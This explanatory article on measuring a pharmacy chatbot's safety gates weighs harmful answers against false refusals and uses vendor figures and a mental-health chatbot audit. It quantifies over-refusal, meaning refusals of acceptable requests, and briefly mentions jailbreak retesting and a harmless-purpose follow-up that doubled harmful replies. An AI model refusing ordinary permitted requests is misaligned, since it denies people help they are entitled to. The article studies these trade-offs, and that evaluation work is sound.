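Anthropic's figures for Opus 5 allow the same calculation for a real change. With the claude.ai instructions, the share of harmless replies to harmful requests rose from 96.34% to 98.54%, and refusals of acceptable requests rose from 0.09% to 0.47%. At the pharmacy's volumes, that would mean about 18 fewer harmful answers and 361 more refusals of acceptable requests, or about 20 extra refusals for each harmful answer avoided. The instructions may not account for all of the change, because the model could always reason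 before replying in the claude.ai tests but only some of the time in the others.

### Limits fixed in advance and weighted scores

One way to choose a gate is to weight each type of error and pick the gate with the lowest weighted total. Another is to set a limit for each type before testing and reject any gate that exceeds a limit. Suppose the pharmacy also has a gate C, and sets limits of 5% for harmful requests answered and 3% for ordinary requests refused.

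| Gate (invented) | Harmful answers | False refusals | Total if a harmful answer counts as 30 refusals | Total if it counts as 100 | Limit exceeded |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80 (10%) | 1,900 (2%) | 4,300 | 9,900 | Harmful answers |
| B | 32 (4%) | 3,800 (4%) | 4,760 | 7,000 | False refusals |
| C | 120 (15%) | 475 (0.5%) | 4,075 | 12,475 | Harmful answers |

With a weight of 30, gate C scores best although it gives the most harmful answers, because its very low refusal rate makes up for them in a weighted score. Under the limits, a low refusal rate can't make up for harmful answers. All three gates fail at least one limit here, so the staff have to repair one or keep the present system. If they relax the refusal limit to 4% after seeing the results, they have chosen gate B and fitted the rule to it. They may have good reasons, but they should record the change, the reasons and who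 approved it.

Limits have a weakness too, because they ignore how far a gate's error rates fall above or below them. A gate with rates of 4.9% and 2.9% would pass, and one with 1% and 3.1% would fail, although the second gives 31 fewer harmful answers for only 190 more refusals. The pharmacy could reserve limits for errors it would never accept more of in exchange for fewer errors of another kind, and use a weighted score to choose among the gates that pass.

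The result also has to be precise enough to compare with a limit. If a chatbot with gate B answered 16 of 400 harmful test requests, the 95% interval for its 4% rate runs from 2.5% to 6.4%, so the test doesn't show that the true rate is below 5%. Showing that would take about 1,800 cases if the observed rate stayed at 4%.

NIST, the US standards agency, recommends setting minimum thresholds and reviewing them as part of a "go/no-go" approval. OpenAI used this kind of rule for GPT-6 Astra, blocking internal use until the model had been tested for whether it behaves as intended. Setting a threshold takes as much value judgement as choosing a weight, but staff set the threshold before they know which gate it will favour.

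### Scenarios that must pass

A gate can meet every limit and still fail in ways nobody would accept. If it misses 2% of the 200 pharmacy customers at serious risk each month, it misses four people, and the rate doesn't show whether their messages were subtle or whether any pharmacist would have recognised the danger. The staff can therefore keep a short list of scenarios the gate must pass, such as the despair version of the painkiller question, a customer who reports an overdose, and a plain request for help drugging someone. A single wrong action in any of them stops the release. The list should also include every attack that has worked before, as OpenAI does when it retests new models against old jailbreaks.

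Each scenario needs many runs, since it takes 299 passes in a row to put the failure rate on one message below 1%. But a rule that allows no failures becomes stricter as the number of runs grows. If a gate fails once in a thousand runs, testing 20 scenarios will catch a failure 33% of the time with 20 runs each, and 99.7% of the time with 299 runs each. A team under pressure could pass more easily by testing less, so the rule has to specify the number of runs.

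The rule also has to forbid retesting a failed gate before it is repaired. A gate that fails 5% of the time has a 36% chance of passing all 20 runs of a scenario. If staff repeat the 20-run test after each failure, the gate's chance of passing at least once in three attempts is 74%.

The staff should rerun the list after every change, including a new model from the supplier, new instructions, a new filter threshold or a new route to the pharmacist. A newer model can be worse on the cases that matter most. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 in June 2026, it reported some regressions in their replies to users discussing suicide and self-harm, and said that new instructions on claude.ai had largely dealt with the problem.

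The pharmacy would not receive those instructions if it bought the bare model. Fable 5 behaved appropriately throughout 58% of simulated conversations about suicide and self-harm without the website's instructions, and 96% with them. For Opus 5, released in July, the figures were 69% and 90%. The bare-model results have margins of error of 14 and 9 points, so they don't show which model is better, but the effect of the instructions is too large to be chance.

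Fixing one failure can also make the chatbot's other replies worse, and a must-pass list covers too few subjects to reveal this. In May 2026 OpenAI tested an update meant to help ChatGPT recognise risk that builds up over time. It also compared replies in everyday chats with and without the update, and found that users had no meaningful preference between them. The pharmacy should likewise rerun its ordinary questions whenever it fixes a grave failure.

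### Why hard tests do not give live rates

Offline tests, which are run before release, mostly contain difficult cases, so their results don't predict how often customers will encounter a failure. In October 2025, OpenAI published both offline and live figures for an update to ChatGPT's default model that was meant to improve replies to people in distress.

| Subject | Offline replies that met OpenAI's standard, before and after | Fall in offline failures | Estimated fall in live failures |
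|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis, mania and similar | 27% and 92% | 89% | 65% |
| Suicide and self-harm | 77% and 91% | 61% | 65% |
| Emotional reliance on the chatbot | 50% and 97% | 94% | About 80% |

Replies improved in both the offline test and live traffic, but by different amounts. On psychosis and mania, the offline test suggests that about one failure in nine remained, while live traffic suggests about one in three. OpenAI's clinicians also found 39% to 52% fewer undesired replies, but they compared the update with an older model, GPT-4o, so their figures are not directly comparable with the other two.

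OpenAI published the relative fall in live failures but not the failure rate itself, so readers cannot calculate how many distressed users still received a poor reply. The 8% offline failure rate for psychosis and mania cannot be used instead, because OpenAI chose those conversations for being likely to produce poor replies.

Offline tests can also disagree with one another. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), issued the same day, reports separate tests of whether replies about self-harm broke OpenAI's rules. Failures fell by 47% in the test about users' intent and by 44% in the test about instructions, compared with 61% in the table. The addendum also lists unwanted changes. The score on extremism fell from 0.933 to 0.925, and the rate of made-up answers to 4,000 short factual questions rose from 49% to 52%. Both changes are small, but a medicines assistant that became kinder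 and less accurate might do more harm than before.

OpenAI tests GPT-6 Astra offline, then monitors the same categories after launch and adjusts its filters. The overall rate at which a live gate steps in also needs careful interpretation. Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables* quotes Anthropic's early figure that more than 95% of Fable 5 sessions involved no fallback, meaning the filters never handed a reply to an older model. The figure describes real use, but it doesn't show how many of the other sessions needed the filters. If the pharmacy's gate stepped in on 5% of conversations, that would be 5,000 a month, of which at most 1,000 could be harmful or involve someone at serious risk.

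### An audit of 20,000 real conversations

*Beyond Simulations* (Stamatis, Meyerhoff and colleagues, January 2026) compares test results with real use for Ash, a chatbot built for mental-health support. Four of the six researchers work for Ash's maker, Slingshot AI. Ash has two safeguards against suicide and self-injury. The language model should point users to crisis resources such as a helpline, and a separate classifier reads users' messages and displays a banner with the same kind of help.

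The researchers ran four published test sets on Ash's model without the classifier, and on GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, mostly with 100 runs per prompt. Two of the sets could no longer separate the models, since all of them replied safely at least 98.9% of the time. In a third, with 30 prompts about self-harm, eating disorders and drugs, 6.2% of Ash's replies were harmful, compared with 20.3% to 52.0% for the GPT models. After a follow-up message that claimed a harmless purpose, Ash's rate doubled to 12.3%. All 18 of the GPT models' published counts of harmful replies are multiples of ten, which would be very unlikely if each set contained about 1,000 separate replies, so the comparison may rest on fewer replies than it appears to.

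The fourth set has 30 questions about suicide that clinicians had rated for risk. Ash never answered the high-risk questions directly, while the GPT models did so 34% to 79% of the time. However, Ash also gave direct answers to only 5% of the very-low-risk questions, such as which US state has the highest suicide rate, while the GPT models always answered these directly. A therapy chatbot may have reason to turn such a question back to the user's own situation, but its avoidance of direct answers to high-risk questions is then weak evidence that it recognises danger.

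To audit real use, Stamatis and colleagues drew 10,000 conversations from September 2025 and 10,000 from December. A language model assessed each conversation four times for signs of suicidal thoughts or self-injury. Two clinical psychologists then read the conversations that the language model had flagged and Ash's classifier had not.

| Step | September | December |
|---|---|---|
| Flags needed from the judge's four runs | 1 | 3 |
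| Conversations flagged by the judge | 576 | 224 |
| Of these, also caught by Ash's classifier | 300 | 156 |
| Read by psychologists | 276 | 68 |
| Risk confirmed | 45 | 35 |
| Risk confirmed, no crisis resources given | 3 | 0 |

All three misses involved self-injury, not suicide. In one, the user's last message contained only an abbreviation that probably meant self-harm. In another, Ash persuaded the user to contact someone but gave no helpline number.

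The researchers' main figure is 3 misses in 800 flagged conversations, or 0.38%. But the psychologists found no risk in 264 of those 800. Without them, the rate is 3 in 536, or 0.56%, and it would be higher if any of the classifier's 456 catches were false alarms, which no psychologist checked. The model missed 3 of the 80 confirmed cases that got past the classifier, or 3.75%. The pharmacy would need this last rate to judge how well its second layer backs up its first.

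Nobody read the 19,200 conversations that the judge did not flag, so the researchers describe their rate as a lower bound. Even if psychologists had read 300 of them at random and found no one at risk, about 190 people in the rest could still have been at risk. The judge's instructions also make some misses likely, because in most cases it should not flag a user who has passive thoughts of death but explicitly denies any intent and is seeking help. The pharmacy's despairing customer, who insists that everything is fine, is similar enough to that user that the judge could miss them.

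The December result doesn't show an improvement on September, because the judge needed three flags instead of one before a conversation reached a psychologist. The gap between test and live failure rates also doesn't show how far the test sets exaggerate, because the tests looked for harmful or direct replies from the model alone, while the audit looked for missing crisis resources from the whole system. The researchers acknowledge that the audit didn't measure false alarms.

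Even so, the audit found things a scripted test would probably have missed. One user had described a private code in which shapes and colours stood for self-harm and how close they were to it, and later wrote only in that code. The classifier missed this, but the model recognised it and offered crisis resources.

### Sampling, privacy and drift

The pharmacy can sample its own traffic with little effort if it first sorts conversations by whether the gate refused them. Suppose gate A refuses 2,620 conversations in a month, 1,900 of them ordinary and 720 harmful. If pharmacists read 300 refusals at random, about 218 will be ordinary, giving an estimate of about 1,900 false refusals for the month, give or take 130. Harmful answers are far harder to find because the other 97,380 conversations contain only 80 of them, or about one in 1,200.

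Staff can have a model choose which conversations people read, as Stamatis and colleagues did. They should also read a random sample of the conversations the model doesn't choose, and use a fixed rule for flagging so that monthly results are comparable.

These checks require reading what people wrote about their health. Stamatis and colleagues used de-identified transcripts from users who had opted in, with approval from a university ethics board. Such safeguards can distort the results. Customers who describe an overdose may be the least willing to let anyone read the conversation, and removing personal details may delete the child's age or weight that a pharmacist needs to judge the reply. The pharmacy can reduce the intrusion by keeping the gate's actions and scores for every conversation but the text of only a sample, which only pharmacists can read. Deleting text early also protects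 customers, but if the pharmacy deletes it after 30 days, nobody can read the conversation behind a complaint that arrives in the sixth week.

Releasing in stages limits the damage from a bad gate. If the pharmacy gives gate B to a random 5% of customers for a month, the gate will refuse about 190 of their 4,750 ordinary requests, compared with 95 under gate A, a clear difference. The same customers will make only about 40 harmful requests, too few to show whether gate B answers fewer of them. The limits set before release should still apply afterwards, with a rule for returning to the previous version if a live rate exceeds its limit.

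Rates will also drift, and the cause may be the assistant, its customers or the measurement. To find out which, the staff can keep a fixed set of scripts along with the assistant's original replies. If the judge scores the old replies differently, the judge has changed. If those scores stay the same but new replies to the same scripts are worse, the assistant has changed, perhaps because the supplier updated the model. If neither has changed and the live rate still rises, customers are probably asking different things.

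Companies that publish scores have the same difficulty. OpenAI warns in the Astra card that its policies, graders and test sets change over time, so readers should generally not compare the card's scores with those in earlier cards. Instead, the card lists current results for earlier models beside Astra's. Errors in the test setup can also look like drift. Nineteen days after publishing the card, OpenAI revised Astra's results on HealthBench, a test of answers about health, because it had misconfigured the evaluation. The pharmacy should date and keep every version of its scripts, judge and settings so that staff can repeat an old test when a number changes.
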